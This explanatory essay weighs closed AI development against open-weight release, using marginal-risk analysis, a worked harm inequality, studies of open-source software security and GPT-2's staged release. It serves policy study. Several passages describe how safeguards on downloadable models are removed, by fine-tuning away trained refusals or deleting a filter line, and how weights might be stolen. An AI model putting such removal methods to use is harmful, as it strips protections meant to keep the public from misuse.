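# Whether closed development of powerful AI is riskier than the misuse it is meant to prevent

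## The argument, the reply and how the two risks can be compared

Some companies keep their most capable AI models on their own servers and sell access to them, partly so that criminals, terrorists and hostile states cannot use the models for cyberattacks, weapons or fraud. Others publish their models for anyone to download. Critics of closed development argue that a small group working out of public view will overlook serious faults in its own systems, and that these faults pose a greater risk than the misuse that closed development prevents. Defenders argue that publishing a model permanently gives everyone access to its dangerous abilities.

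### Weights, access and safeguards

The dispute is about access to a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training and uses to turn a request into an answer. Anyone who has the weights can run and modify the model. Developers of open-weight models let anyone download the weights. The developer of a closed model keeps them, and other people use the model, if at all, through the developer's service. People often call open-weight models "open source", but most developers who publish weights keep back the training code and data, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review to which more than 100 experts contributed.

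Several steps separate a fully closed model from a fully open one. The table condenses Bengio and colleagues' scale and adds what the developer can still control at each step.

| Level of access | What outsiders can do | What the developer still controls |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing directly | Everything |
| Application or programming interface | Send requests and read the answers | Filters, monitoring, account bans, withdrawal of the model |
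| Interface with fine-tuning | Train a version of the model further on their own data | The same, and inspection of the data they submit |
| Open weights | Download, run, modify and copy the model | Licence terms, which are hard to enforce |
| Open weights, data and code | Also study and repeat the training | Licence terms, if it sets any |

A developer that runs the model on its own servers can read requests, block some of them and ban the people who send them. It loses these powers once others run the weights on their own machines, because it can no longer see their requests (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, 2024). Filters attached to a downloadable model are easy to remove. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) reports that a user could disable the safety filter of Stable Diffusion, an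 image generator, by deleting one line of code. Refusals that a developer trains into the weights take more work to remove, but fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of data) can remove them.

The safeguard that best survives release is filtering harmful material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which this filtering resisted malicious fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences that developers added after training. Filtering may also remove useful abilities, and attackers who have harmful examples can still retrain a model on them. Hosting sites can also take down dangerous versions, which stops many casual users but does little against someone who has kept a copy.

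"Closed" can mean at least three things. A company may withhold the weights of a model that it sells. It may stop publishing research, so that outsiders do not learn how it trained the model or what its safety tests found. It may also run models internally that outsiders cannot examine, whether or not it later releases them. A company may do one of these without the others. For example, it could publish the weights of last year's model without disclosing what it runs internally today, or let outside inspectors examine its internal models without publishing any weights. *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (Bostrom, 2017) notes more generally that openness has many dimensions, including code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals, and that each is a matter of degree.

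### The case against closed development

The argument is easiest to test as a set of premises:

1. Powerful models have many serious flaws, some of a kind that nobody has thought to look for.
2. The developer's own staff are too few, and too alike in training and incentives, to find most of them.
3. Outsiders would find many of the flaws that the staff miss, but they need access to the model to do so.
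4. Flaws that nobody finds in time cause great harm, more than the misuse that closure prevents.

If all four hold, closed development is the more dangerous course.

Few people dispute that models have many flaws. Seger and colleagues, who want developers to withhold some future models, accept that new abilities appear unpredictably, sometimes many months after release, and that exploring them will take a large pool of contributors. People disagree more about whether insiders miss most of the important flaws. Seger and colleagues describe an early trial in which OpenAI invited the public to report safety failures in ChatGPT. OpenAI received more than 1,500 submissions and judged that they added few discoveries to those its internal testers had made. This is weak evidence that insiders find most of the important flaws, because OpenAI was assessing its own work and the public could test only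 the ordinary chat service.

How much access outsiders need depends on the work. Someone who measures how a model responds to dangerous requests can usually do so through an interface. Alignment research, which tries to make a model's behaviour fit human intentions, usually requires fine-tuning the model. Interpretability research, which traces how a model's internal workings produce its answers, requires the weights or something close to them. Access may not be enough, because outside researchers often lack the computing power to run the largest models. Bengio and colleagues write that open weights make it more likely, though not certain, that someone finds a harmful flaw, because more people can test the model.

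The argument depends most on its claim about harm, which has the least support. That claim also relies on an unstated step, because finding a flaw prevents harm only if somebody repairs it and the repair reaches the people who use the model. A closed developer that knows about a flaw and chooses to act can repair its service for every customer in an afternoon, but nobody can do that for weights already on thousands of machines.

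### The reply

Defenders of closure start from the fact that an open release cannot be undone. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) call open-weight releases "one-directional" because a developer can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one. The admission carries some weight because Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes open-weight models itself, produced the framework jointly with Concordia AI, a safety organisation. If a released model turns out to help with weapons or break-ins, the developer has no remedy, and a determined user can strip out the safeguards trained into the model before release.

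The rest of the reply concerns the balance between attack and defence. Publishing a weakness helps people who want to exploit it and people who want to repair it, and Seger and colleagues take from Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe a list of conditions that decide which side gains more:

- whether attackers or defenders would have obtained the knowledge anyway;
- whether each side can understand and apply it;
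- how many extra people will work on a defence;
- whether an effective defence exists;
- how easily that defence spreads to everyone who needs it.

For ordinary software, the answers mostly favour openness. Attackers often find the bugs on their own, a patch usually removes the bug completely, and automatic updates distribute the patch. How far the security record of open-source code supports this is a separate question. For AI models, the answers look worse for the defender. Developers often cannot find the cause of a bad behaviour in the weights, repairs tend to be partial, and some defences lie outside the model, in laboratories or public institutions that change slowly.

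Users also have different incentives to update. A software patch normally leaves the user better off, but a safety update to a model often removes an ability, and anyone who wants that ability, for innocent or criminal purposes, has a reason to keep the old version. Seger and colleagues nevertheless describe the conclusion that open release favours attackers as tentative, and expect the balance to vary from model to model.

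The reply assumes that keeping a model closed prevents misuse, but closed models can still be misused. People trick them into answering forbidden requests, and thieves may steal their weights. Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, but they cite research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers. A successful thief would have the model without its safeguards, and the model would not have had the public scrutiny that open release brings.

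### From OpenAI's founding to 2023

The present dispute grew out of an older one about research. When OpenAI announced itself as a non-profit in December 2015, it promised to encourage its researchers to publish papers, blog posts and code, and to share any patents with the world. In the same announcement, it warned of the damage that human-level AI could do "if built or used incorrectly". An article that month in the trade magazine Elektor, *OpenAI* (2015), presented the openness as protection against a few people controlling such a system.

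Bostrom expected more openness to be mostly beneficial in the short term, but he doubted that it would protect anyone in the long run. He thought that near the arrival of very advanced AI, publishing code, science and perhaps capabilities could bring competitors so close together that any developer who slowed down for safety would lose the race. He looked more favorably on openness about safety measures and goals, and on partial openness that let outsiders contribute to a project's safety work and supervise its plans. His position fits neither camp, because someone who accepts it would publish safety findings and admit outside supervisors but keep the most powerful methods private.

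By 2023 the debate had moved from publishing papers to releasing model weights, and the argument for openness had become more political. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group fast.ai, attacked proposals to license the development of the most capable models. He argued that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose tool won't be used for harm, so regulators who demand such a guarantee push developers to offer the public only a narrow, supervised service while the companies' own staff keep the full model. If AI becomes very powerful, those staff will have far more power than the public, and everyone who wants that power will try to get a full model through theft, bribery or spending the roughly $100 million that he estimated a leading model then cost. Howard preferred to let experts in security, biology and other fields study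 the full models and use them to build defences.

Howard wrote in his essay that models cause no harm until someone uses them, so developing a model "cannot be a harmful activity". But the case against closed development, which is his own side of the debate, now rests partly on the opposite view. A model running in an internal test is already in use, even if no customer has seen it, and it can do damage there.

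Later that year, Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* gathered 1,821 signatures, including those of the security specialist Bruce Schneier and of Yann LeCun, then at Meta. The signatories granted that criminals can abuse open models and that careless firms can deploy them badly, but replied that the same is true of proprietary technology. They argued that public scrutiny makes technology safer and that openness is "an antidote, not a poison". LeCun went further. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, quotes him in an explainer on open models as rating the short-term dangers of proprietary AI "considerably higher than any imagined catastrophe" from the misuse of open systems. He was worried that a few companies' systems would come to mediate what everyone reads and watches. Because his argument is about control, it could be right even if closed developers found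 every flaw in their models.

### The exchange of July 2026

Reports circulated in July 2026 that some US officials were considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. On July 24, more than 200 companies and other organisations responded with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The signatories include Google, Meta, Nvidia, Amazon and OpenAI, which keeps its strongest models closed. Anthropic did not sign the letter.

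Most of the letter is about economics. The signatories write that open weights let start-ups and universities build on advanced models without training their own, keep prices down through competition, and free customers from dependence on one supplier. They ask policymakers to widen access to computing power, fund shared training assets such as datasets and evaluation tools, and avoid premature restrictions on open models. They also defend distillation, the practice of training one model on the outputs of another, and want the law to deal separately with unlawful copying.

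On safety, the signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", since the developer loses control of them and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They give two reasons against prohibition. First, defenders need models as capable as those attackers use to detect and rehearse attacks. Second, closed models are not inherently safe, because they can be "breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect". The signatories think that concentrating advanced AI in a few closed models makes this worse by creating single points of failure. They argue that a broad community that can examine open weights would find vulnerabilities and develop safeguards, as they believe happened with open-source software.

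The claim about undetectable failure sums up the case against closure. The signatories give no example of such a failure or estimate of its likely harm, and their comparison with software does not address the difficulty of distributing repairs. They are careful, however, to object only to relying "solely" on closed models, which is compatible with keeping some models closed.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, replied three days later. He denied that the company had ever sought a ban on open-weight models, and called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. His greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will build stronger AI than the United States and use it for military dominance or repression. He argued that publishing weights hardly matters to that danger, since the worst such model might be one that a state trains in secret for its own army. His second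 fear is misuse in cyberattacks or biological attacks, along with models whose aims go wrong. He thinks open weights are potentially riskier here, because guardrails and monitoring are hard to apply and nobody can withdraw the weights. A ban on use by American businesses would not help, because legitimate American businesses are not the ones likely to carry out such attacks.

Amodei proposed three measures in its place: keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, stopping industrial-scale distillation, and requiring safety tests of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. He agreed with the signatories about access, competition and customers' control. He disagreed that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, or that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and thought the reverse at least as likely. He gave the example of biology,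 where a capable model might help someone quickly turn a pandemic-level virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while a defence would take years even in the best case. He wanted tests before release to settle such questions.

Neither side wants a general ban, and both admit that developers lose control of model weights once they release them. They disagree mainly about whether attackers or defenders gain more from access, and the answer may differ between fields. A software company can install a patch within days of learning about a security flaw, whereas a vaccine needs trials, factories and clinics. Evidence from cybersecurity therefore cannot show who gains more in biology.

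Amodei did not directly answer the charge that closed models fail where outsiders cannot see. Mandatory testing of closed models would address part of this concern, but the tests would have to begin during development to prevent harm that a model does inside the company before release. It is also unclear whether openness increases every danger on his list. Tse and colleagues left loss of control out of their framework because they found no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse. The field has little evidence, so this does not show that publishing weights has no effect, and they intend to add the subject if the evidence changes.

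Both camps have money at stake. In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* (2026), Yoav Artzi points out that free models threaten the valuations of OpenAI and Anthropic. He adds that Nvidia gains when many customers train and run models but none is strong enough to design its own chips, and that Hugging Face's business is a platform for sharing models. Artzi, a Cornell professor who discloses that Google DeepMind also employs him, counts his fellow academics among the interested parties because open models sustain their research.

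### Marginal risk

That an open model can help a criminal does not show that its release did harm. The criminal might have used a search engine, an older model or a closed service with weak safeguards. Kapoor and colleagues therefore ask about marginal risk: the misuse that an open release adds beyond what people could already do with closed models and existing technology. They set out six steps for estimating it:

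1. Name the threat, the people behind it and their resources.
2. Establish how much of this harm happens without open models.
3. Establish which defences already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the harm despite those defences.
5. Ask how easily new defences could absorb the addition.
6. State the assumptions and the uncertainty.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the steps to seven studies of different kinds of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. They concluded that those six studies did not by themselves demonstrate added risk, not that the studies were wrong. For example, one study had shown that open language models could give accurate information about dangerous pathogens, but the same information was already on the internet.

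Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor found clear evidence of added harm from open image models. In Princeton Engineering's *Is AI too dangerous to release openly?* (2024), they describe how people used offshoots of Stable Diffusion to make sexual images of real people without their consent. When someone made such images of the singer Taylor Swift with a closed Microsoft model, Microsoft quickly fixed the fault, but no one could do the same for the open model. Narayanan and Kapoor found very little comparable evidence for language models. However, their review covered the models of 2023 and early 2024, and its reassuring findings about hacking and biology cannot be assumed to hold for much stronger ones.

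How much risk a release adds depends on the baseline. A model may add a great deal of risk compared with a world without AI but almost none compared with an open model released the month before. Bengio and colleagues warn that comparing each release with the latest open model becomes too lenient over time, since a series of releases can each add an acceptable amount of risk and together raise the total substantially.

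### Closure and release as an inequality

Marginal risk covers one side of the comparison, and the case against closure supplies the other. Let F be the extra harm from flaws that nobody finds or repairs because the model is closed. Let C be the extra harm from concentrating control over the model in a few hands. Let M be the misuse that closure prevents, that is, the misuse to expect with open weights minus the misuse to expect with a closed model. Closure is then the worse choice when

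F + C > M.

The numbers in this example are invented, and harm is expected harm in millions of dollars a year. A model has 20 serious flaws, each of which will cause 10 in harm if it isn't fixed. The developer's staff find 12. With open weights, outsiders would find 6 of the remaining 8, but only half the users would install the repairs, so release would avert as much harm as 3 full repairs, and F is 30. Assume C is 10. Misuse would cause 100 in harm with open weights and 20 with a closed model, because some people would still get past the safeguards, so M is 80. Since F + C is only 40, keeping the model closed causes less harm.

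Now suppose that another company has already published a model of similar ability. Most criminals use that one, so the harm from misuse is 90 if the developer keeps its own model closed and 100 if it publishes, and M drops to 10. The terms on the other side also shrink. F falls to, say, 20 because researchers can discover some shared flaws by studying the published model, and C falls to 5 because control is already less concentrated.

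| Invented case | F | C | F + C | M | Worse choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No similar open model exists | 30 | 10 | 40 | 80 | Open release |
| A similar open model exists | 20 | 5 | 25 | 10 | Closure |

The answer reverses even though the model is the same. It therefore depends heavily on how long the best open models take to catch up with the best closed ones, since a developer's secrecy prevents little misuse once an equivalent is free to download. The problem of small steps also arises in this example, because ten releases in a row could each add 10 to yearly misuse and pass the test, while together adding 100.

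There are also ways to lower F other than open release. Seger and colleagues recommend access for independent auditors, research interfaces that permit flexible fine-tuning, downloads for vetted groups, and staged release, in which a developer publishes in steps and watches for harm between them. In the case with no similar open model, if outside auditors find only 4 of the 8 missed flaws, the developer repairs its own service for every user at once and averts 40, more than the 30 that open release would have averted, with little added misuse. This advantage disappears if the developer picks lenient auditors or ignores what they report, which is why Seger and colleagues want someone else to choose the auditors and want regulators to require the developer to respond.

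Irreversibility complicates the comparison. A developer who is unsure of M can wait, learn more and publish later, but cannot undo publication. This favours starting closed, provided that the harm from F is not large in the meantime. Howard argues that closed development may also be irreversible, because once a few companies hold most of the power that AI confers, the rest of society may be unable to take it back.

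The terms are hard to estimate from real events. Developers of open-weight models cannot observe what people do with downloaded copies, so known cases of misuse understate the total by an unknown amount. Similarly, outsiders learn of many flaws in closed models only when the developer discloses them or when the damage reaches someone else's computers.

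## Open and closed software: whether more reviewers make code safer

The claim that outsiders find flaws faster comes from software, which has a much longer record of open and closed development than AI. Open-source projects publish their source code, the text that programmers write. Vendors of closed-source software usually ship only object code, which computers run but people can hardly read. Attackers target both kinds, and public databases list the security flaws reported in each.

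### Raymond's law and Kerckhoffs's principle

In *The Cathedral and the Bazaar* (1997), the programmer Eric Raymond argued from the history of Linux that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". He called this Linus's law, after Linux's creator, Linus Torvalds. In a fuller and more careful version, he wrote that with enough testers and co-developers, someone will quickly pin down almost every problem, and the fix will be obvious to someone. He contrasted this with the older practice of having a dedicated few examine a program for months before they trust it.

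Linus's law concerns bugs in general. Most bugs annoy the people who run into them, but a security flaw may annoy nobody until an attacker uses it. Raymond's condition that there be enough reviewers is easy to overlook, because publishing code lets many people read it but doesn't make them do so. The law also doesn't cover what happens after someone writes the fix.

In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs published six rules for military ciphers. One of them, now known as Kerckhoffs's principle, is that a cipher must not depend on secrecy and must cause no trouble if the enemy steals it. Only the key, a short secret that the users can change, has to stay hidden. The principle requires designers to assume that the enemy knows the method, but it does not require them to publish it. It also does not imply that helpful reviewers will appear if the method becomes public. A company can therefore follow the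 principle and keep its code closed.

### Anderson's model of testers and attackers

Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge, asked whether publishing code helps attackers or defenders more. His answer in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002) was that under ideal conditions it helps both equally. The argument treats an attacker as one more tester, who happens to keep what he finds:

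1. Each bug *i* has a failure rate E_i, the chance that an hour of testing sets it off. A bug with a rate of 1/1,000 shows itself about once in 1,000 hours.
2. The chance that the bug is still undetected after *t* hours is e^(−E_i t). Testers therefore find the easy bugs early, and the bugs that remain are ever harder to set off.
3. Programmers repair each bug as soon as someone finds it. To get the failure rate of the whole program, add up the rates of all the bugs, each multiplied by the chance that the bug is still there: E(t) = Σ E_i e^(−E_i t) ≈ K/t. The constant K depends on how good the code was to begin with. Ten times as much testing makes the program fail a tenth as often.
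4. The vendor now withholds the source code, which makes every bug λ times harder to find for testers and attackers alike. Each rate falls to E_i/λ.
5. An attacker needs λ times as long to find any given bug, but the testing has also been only 1/λ as effective and has left more bugs behind. The failure rate is (1/λ) × K/(t/λ), which is again K/t.

Suppose K is 1, testers have worked for 10,000 hours, and λ is 5, the top of a range Anderson cites for mature software. The formula then gives four results, depending on who can read the source code.

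| Who has the source code | Testing, in hours with source | Attacker's average time to find a flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Testers and attackers | 10,000 | 10,000 hours |
| Neither | 2,000 | 10,000 hours |
| Testers only | 10,000 | 50,000 hours |
| Attackers only, after a theft | 2,000 | 2,000 hours |

The top two rows show Anderson's equivalence. The third row is the best case for a vendor, whose own staff test with the source code while attackers work without it. Anderson expected this advantage to fade once a product is released to the public. Even if λ were 100, 20,000 outside testers without the source would find as many bugs as 200 staff with it, and few vendors employ that many testers. The theft row is not in his paper, but it follows from the same formula and shows the risk to a closed developer if its source is stolen after outsiders did most of the testing without it.

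In the main text of his derivation, Anderson omits the factor E_i from the sum, so it gives the number of undetected bugs instead of the rate at which they cause failures. His appendix has the right form, and the error does not affect the result. A more important problem is that the appendix proves only an upper limit on the failure rate, which after *t* hours cannot exceed the original number of bugs divided by *t*. The claim that the rate also stays close to K/t, instead of dropping far below it, rests on a looser argument and on observations of real systems such as IBM's mainframe software. That claim holds when a program has bugs of every degree of difficulty.

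It fails for a program with, say, ten bugs that are all equally hard to find. Suppose each bug turns up about once in 1,000 hours of testing with the source code and once in 5,000 hours without it. After 500 hours of testing, an attacker would find about 6 bugs per 1,000 hours in the open version and about 2 in the closed one. After 5,000 hours of testing, those rates would fall to 0.07 and 0.7. The closed program is safer until testers have put in about 2,000 hours. After that, the open one is safer because its testers have removed nearly all the bugs.

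In the revised paper, *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)* (2005), Anderson argued that open and closed systems are equivalent if they have many independent bugs, which people discover at random and developers fix immediately. Most of the paper is about how real systems depart from these conditions, and he never claimed that the choice between open and closed makes no difference in practice.

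- **Code quality.** Programmers who expect others to read their work may write it more carefully, which lowers K for open code.
- **Hostile testers.** Evaluators whom the vendor pays are often much worse at finding flaws than competitors or students who want the glory.
- **Reluctant vendors.** IBM fixed mainframe bugs the eighth time that customers reported them. Anderson's team once gave a vendor nine months' notice of a flaw, and its departments spent all nine arguing over which was to blame.
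- **New kinds of attack.** When a researcher publishes one, attackers can search open code for it right away, while testing a closed program for it takes longer.
- **Related bugs.** Banks used obscure processors to protect cash-machine PINs for about 20 years. After researchers published the first attacks in 2000, others soon found many more, and the technology lost most of its value.
- **Dull code.** Volunteers fix what irritates them, so an enemy government may examine a neglected device driver more closely than they do.
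- **Slow users.** Most network attacks at the time used flaws that vendors had already patched but customers had not.

Anderson thought that one departure favours attackers whether the code is open or closed. If a system has a million bugs, each of which appears once in a billion hours, an attacker needs only one and will find it in about 1,000 hours. A defender who works for a million hours will find about 1,000 bugs, so the chance that the attacker's bug is among them is only one in a thousand.

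### What studies of real code found

In *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, Rescorla doubted that searching for flaws is worthwhile. If each bug is found so rarely that defenders seldom remove the one an attacker would have found, announcing a flaw mainly endangers people who have not yet installed the fix. From his data, he could not rule out that people find flaws in a given program at a constant rate for years, as if the supply never ran down.

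Ozment and Schechter, in *Milk or Wine* (2006), tested this on OpenBSD, an open-source operating system. They traced 140 flaws reported over seven and a half years back to the version that introduced each, and found that 87 were already in the oldest version studied. Reports of these old flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second, so the number left to find does shrink, but slowly. Half of the old flaws that people eventually reported had survived at least 2.6 years after the oldest version's release, even though the code was public and its developers put security first.

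Later evidence gives Raymond's claim a little more support. In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the OpenBSD record to 2020 and added 1,630 flaws in the open-source browser Firefox. The median flaw lasted 477 days in OpenBSD and 308 in Firefox, from the release that contained it to the release of a patch. They suggest that Firefox's larger community of developers, its test versions and its bug-tracking system may explain the difference. But Firefox also had nearly ten times as many known flaws per line of code, so its flaws may have been fixed sooner because more of them were easy to find.

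Neither study compares open code with closed. Schryen (2011), in *Is Open Source Security a Myth?*, compared eight open and nine closed programs, all widely used and chosen for their similar functions. He took reported flaws from the US National Vulnerability Database and collected the patch records by hand. The median share of highly severe flaws was 30% for the open programs and 46% for the closed ones. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.06), but a test on 17 programs could easily miss a real difference of that size.

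Patching varied more. The median share of reported flaws still unpatched was 17.6% for open programs and 30.4% for closed ones. But Microsoft alone had left 4% unpatched in Office 2003 and 66% in Internet Explorer 7. Schryen concluded that the vendor's policy matters more than whether the code is open.

A count of flaws can mislead. Internet Explorer 7 and Firefox 2 came out within a week of each other in October 2006, and by early 2009 the database listed 74 flaws in Internet Explorer and 167 in Firefox. But 49 of Internet Explorer's flaws had no patch, compared with 34 of Firefox's. Schryen's earlier paper on the same 17 programs, *Security of Open Source and Closed Source Software* (2009), found that flaws were reported more often in the open programs in half of his comparisons, with no difference in the others. More reports could mean worse code or more people looking. Closed vendors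 can also quietly fix flaws that their own staff find, and those flaws never enter the data.

Attackers use published code too. Sam Ransbotham of Boston College studied attempts to exploit known flaws. According to LinuxInsider, he found that attackers were more likely to exploit flaws in open-source software, and that they began sooner and tried more often. This is evidence against Anderson's equivalence in the period just after a flaw becomes known, when users have not yet patched their software.

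More contributors can also make code worse. Fred Brooks, who wrote a classic book on managing programmers, warned that each person added to a team takes up everyone else's time in training and coordination. Meneely and Williams (2009) tested this "too many cooks" view against Linus's law using the change records of a Linux kernel, and Meneely and Williams (2010) repeated the work on the PHP programming language and the network tool Wireshark. Meneely summarized the three projects in his dissertation, *Investigating the Relationship between Developer Collaboration and Software Security* (2011), and reported that files changed by six or more developers were more likely to have a security flaw after release. The files that many people edit may also be the largest and most important, so the extra developers may not have caused the flaws. The findings also concern people who write code, so Raymond's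 claim could still be true of people who only read and test it.

All these studies are weakened because nobody records how many hours people spent looking for flaws. *Software Security Economics* (Neuhaus and Plattner, 2012) examined 292 reports of flaws in Mozilla's software and found that the number of people committing fixes rose and fell in proportion to the number of fixes. A drop in fixes may therefore mean that the code has improved or that people have turned to other work.

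### Heartbleed and the xz backdoor

OpenSSL is an open-source library that encrypts traffic for a large share of the world's websites. A version released in March 2012 contained a routine for keeping connections open that did not check whether the other computer had sent as much data as it reported. Anyone could overstate the amount, and the server would reply with up to 64 kilobytes of its own memory, which might hold passwords or private keys. An engineer at Google and a team at the Finnish company Codenomicon independently found the flaw, which became known as Heartbleed, and the OpenSSL project announced it and released a fix in April 2014.

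The faulty lines in OpenSSL had been public for two years, but almost nobody had read them, even though thousands of companies depended on them. The project had one full-time developer and received about $2,000 a year in donations. Jim Zemlin of the Linux Foundation said of such cases that "the eyeballs weren't really looking" (Internet News, *Linus' Law is Alive and Well for Software Security*, 2015).

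After Heartbleed, companies paid for more staff. By the end of 2016 the developers were making three times as many changes a month, and people had found and fixed 91 security flaws. Openness made this recovery possible, since outsiders could pay for work on code they did not own. But the reviewers that Raymond's law depends on came only after an emergency.

The flaw in xz Utils, a small compression tool that comes with most Linux systems, was deliberate. Someone using the name Jia Tan contributed useful work for more than two years, won the trust of the tool's only maintainer and became a co-maintainer. In February 2024 Jia Tan released a version with a backdoor. On some systems it would have let the holder of a secret key take control through SSH, the standard program for remote login. The harmful code was in test files that people cannot read as text. The script that activated it was in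 the release package but not in the public repository, where reviewers usually look.

Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, was testing a database when he noticed logins taking about half a second longer than they should. He traced the delay to xz and published his findings on March 29, five weeks after the release. The backdoor had reached test versions of Debian and Fedora, but not the stable versions that most servers run.

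Freund could trace the malware because the software was open, but that openness also let the attacker join the project. The discovery depended on one curious person and clumsy malware. Closed code does not prevent such attacks either. In 2020 intruders put a backdoor into SolarWinds' closed network-management software, which the company then sent to as many as 18,000 customers in a routine update. One of the victims, a security firm, discovered the backdoor months later.

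### From source code to model weights

A programmer who reads the Heartbleed routine can see that a check is missing, but no one can read model weights this way, because no single number accounts for a bad answer. Reviewers mostly learn about a model by running it, as testers without source code do with a program. With the weights, they can also calculate which changes to a request would alter the answer. In Anderson's terms, λ is the factor by which a flaw is harder to find through an interface than with the weights. It is probably close to 1 for flaws that turn up in ordinary conversation and much larger for those that appear only in rare conditions.

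An AI service also includes a lot of ordinary software, such as request filters, login systems and the tools a model uses to act on other computers. The security record of open and closed code, including the old bugs that AI models have recently found in open-source programs, applies directly to these parts.

Kerckhoffs's principle supports open weights less than it may seem to. Applied to a closed model, it means that filters and refusals should hold up even if attackers know how they work. A developer can meet that standard, and publish the design of its safeguards, without releasing the weights. The weights are more like the key than the method, but a cipher's users can replace a stolen key, while a company cannot change a stolen copy of its model. A developer whose safety depends on keeping the weights secret therefore has the kind of weakness Kerckhoffs warned about, and publishing them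 would not fix it.

Anderson's result also covers only part of the dispute. He compared attackers and defenders who are both looking for flaws. A criminal who downloads a capable model and asks it to write malware does not need a flaw, because the model is working as it should. No number of reviewers cancels this advantage. The evidence from software therefore bears on F, the harm from flaws that persist because a model is closed, but not on M, the misuse that closure prevents.

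Even for F, several of Anderson's conditions are doubtful. He assumed that developers repair each bug at once and never reintroduce an old one. Repairs to a model are often partial, and a new training run changes all the weights, so a fault found in one version may return in the next. Testing improves software because most of the code stays the same. In the last version of OpenBSD that Ozment and Schechter examined, at least 61% of the lines had not changed in seven and a half years. AI developers often replace their leading models within a year, which is less time than it took to find the median OpenBSD flaw. Reviewers may not have long enough with any one model for openness to help, unless much of what they learn also applies to its successor.

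### Finding, fixing and installing

Openness can speed up finding a flaw but also slow down installing the fix. The table compares the stages for three kinds of system.

| Stage | Open-source program | Closed model offered as a service | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding | Anyone can read and test the code | Staff have full access; outsiders can send requests | Anyone can run, probe and retrain the model |
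| Fixing | Anyone can propose a patch, which usually removes the bug | Only the developer can act; it can retrain the model or add a filter | Anyone can retrain the model, but the repair may be partial |
| Installing | Users and distributors must update | The developer updates the service for everyone at once | Each operator decides, and old copies keep working |

Open-source programs already have trouble after a flaw is found. Outsiders do find flaws, and public records name 2,193 different people and organisations as the reporters of 4,756 of them in Mozilla's programs, the Apache web server, PHP and the Linux kernel. But in a large sample of open-source security fixes, 7% did not fully close the hole. *Vulnerability management in Linux distributions* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) points out that open-source developers often do not control distribution and rely on Linux distributors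 to pass their fixes on to millions of users. Attackers who watch the public repositories can sometimes see a fix weeks or months before those users receive it.

The effect of the last stage, when each user installs the patch, is hard to estimate. Shi and colleagues define this stage separately but had to leave it out of their analysis because only the users know when it happens.

Open weights reduce exposure to a flaw only when they save more time in finding it than they add in installing the repair. In an invented example, outsiders with the weights find a flaw after 60 days, the developer repairs it in 20, and a typical operator installs the new version 90 days later, for a total of 170 days. With a closed model, staff find the same flaw after 200 days and repair it in 20, and every customer has the repair that day, for a total of 220 days. The typical operator of the open model is therefore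 safe 50 days sooner, though anyone who never updates stays exposed. If the closed developer had let outside researchers in and they had found the flaw after 100 days, its customers would have been safe after 120.

A closed developer gets this advantage only if it acts on reported flaws. Internet Explorer 7 had a wealthy vendor with a well-developed update system, but two-thirds of its reported flaws had no patch. Anderson noted that security researchers were starting to favor telling the vendor first and publishing after a fixed period, since vendors may do little without the threat of publication. The same policy could work for closed models if outsiders had enough access to find flaws and were free to publish them.

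Closed-source software is also a poor guide to AI models that a company uses only internally. Windows and Internet Explorer were closed, but millions of people ran them, and hostile outsiders tested them every day. In Anderson's model, this public use soon outweighs any testing the vendor's staff can do. An internal AI model has no such users. Its developer can fix a flaw in minutes, but staff must first find it themselves or learn of it from the damage it causes.

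## GPT-2 and gpt-oss: forecasting misuse before weights are released

A developer considering an open release has to forecast how much harm criminals would do with a model that works as intended, because it cannot take the weights back. Studies of software cannot show how much harm to expect. OpenAI faced this problem with two language models, GPT-2 in 2019 and gpt-oss in 2025. It withheld the full GPT-2 for nine months and found almost no misuse. Before releasing gpt-oss, it tried to make the model as dangerous as it could and measured how dangerous it became.

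### GPT-2 and the staged release of 2019

OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. The full version could continue a prompt with several paragraphs of coherent prose. It had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that make up a model's weights. OpenAI's February 2019 announcement, *Better language models and their implications*, lists the misuses the company feared: misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive social media posts, spam and phishing. OpenAI therefore published a much smaller version and withheld the full model's weights, the training code and the data.

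The company did not expect to keep the method secret permanently. It knew that some outside researchers could reproduce the model. It hoped to limit who did so first and to give the field time to discuss how to publish such work. It was not sure the decision was right, and called it an experiment.

In May OpenAI adopted a staged release of the larger versions and let selected partners study the largest ones early. Researchers at Cornell University, one of the partners, asked people to rate how credible they found text from three of the versions.

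| Released in 2019 | Parameters | Credibility of the text, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Not reported |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

The small rise from 6.72 to 6.91 made OpenAI more willing to publish the full model. But the company had released the 774-million-parameter version only three months earlier. The full model scored 0.84 higher than the May version. Comparing it only with the latest release left out most of that rise, which is the problem of small steps again.

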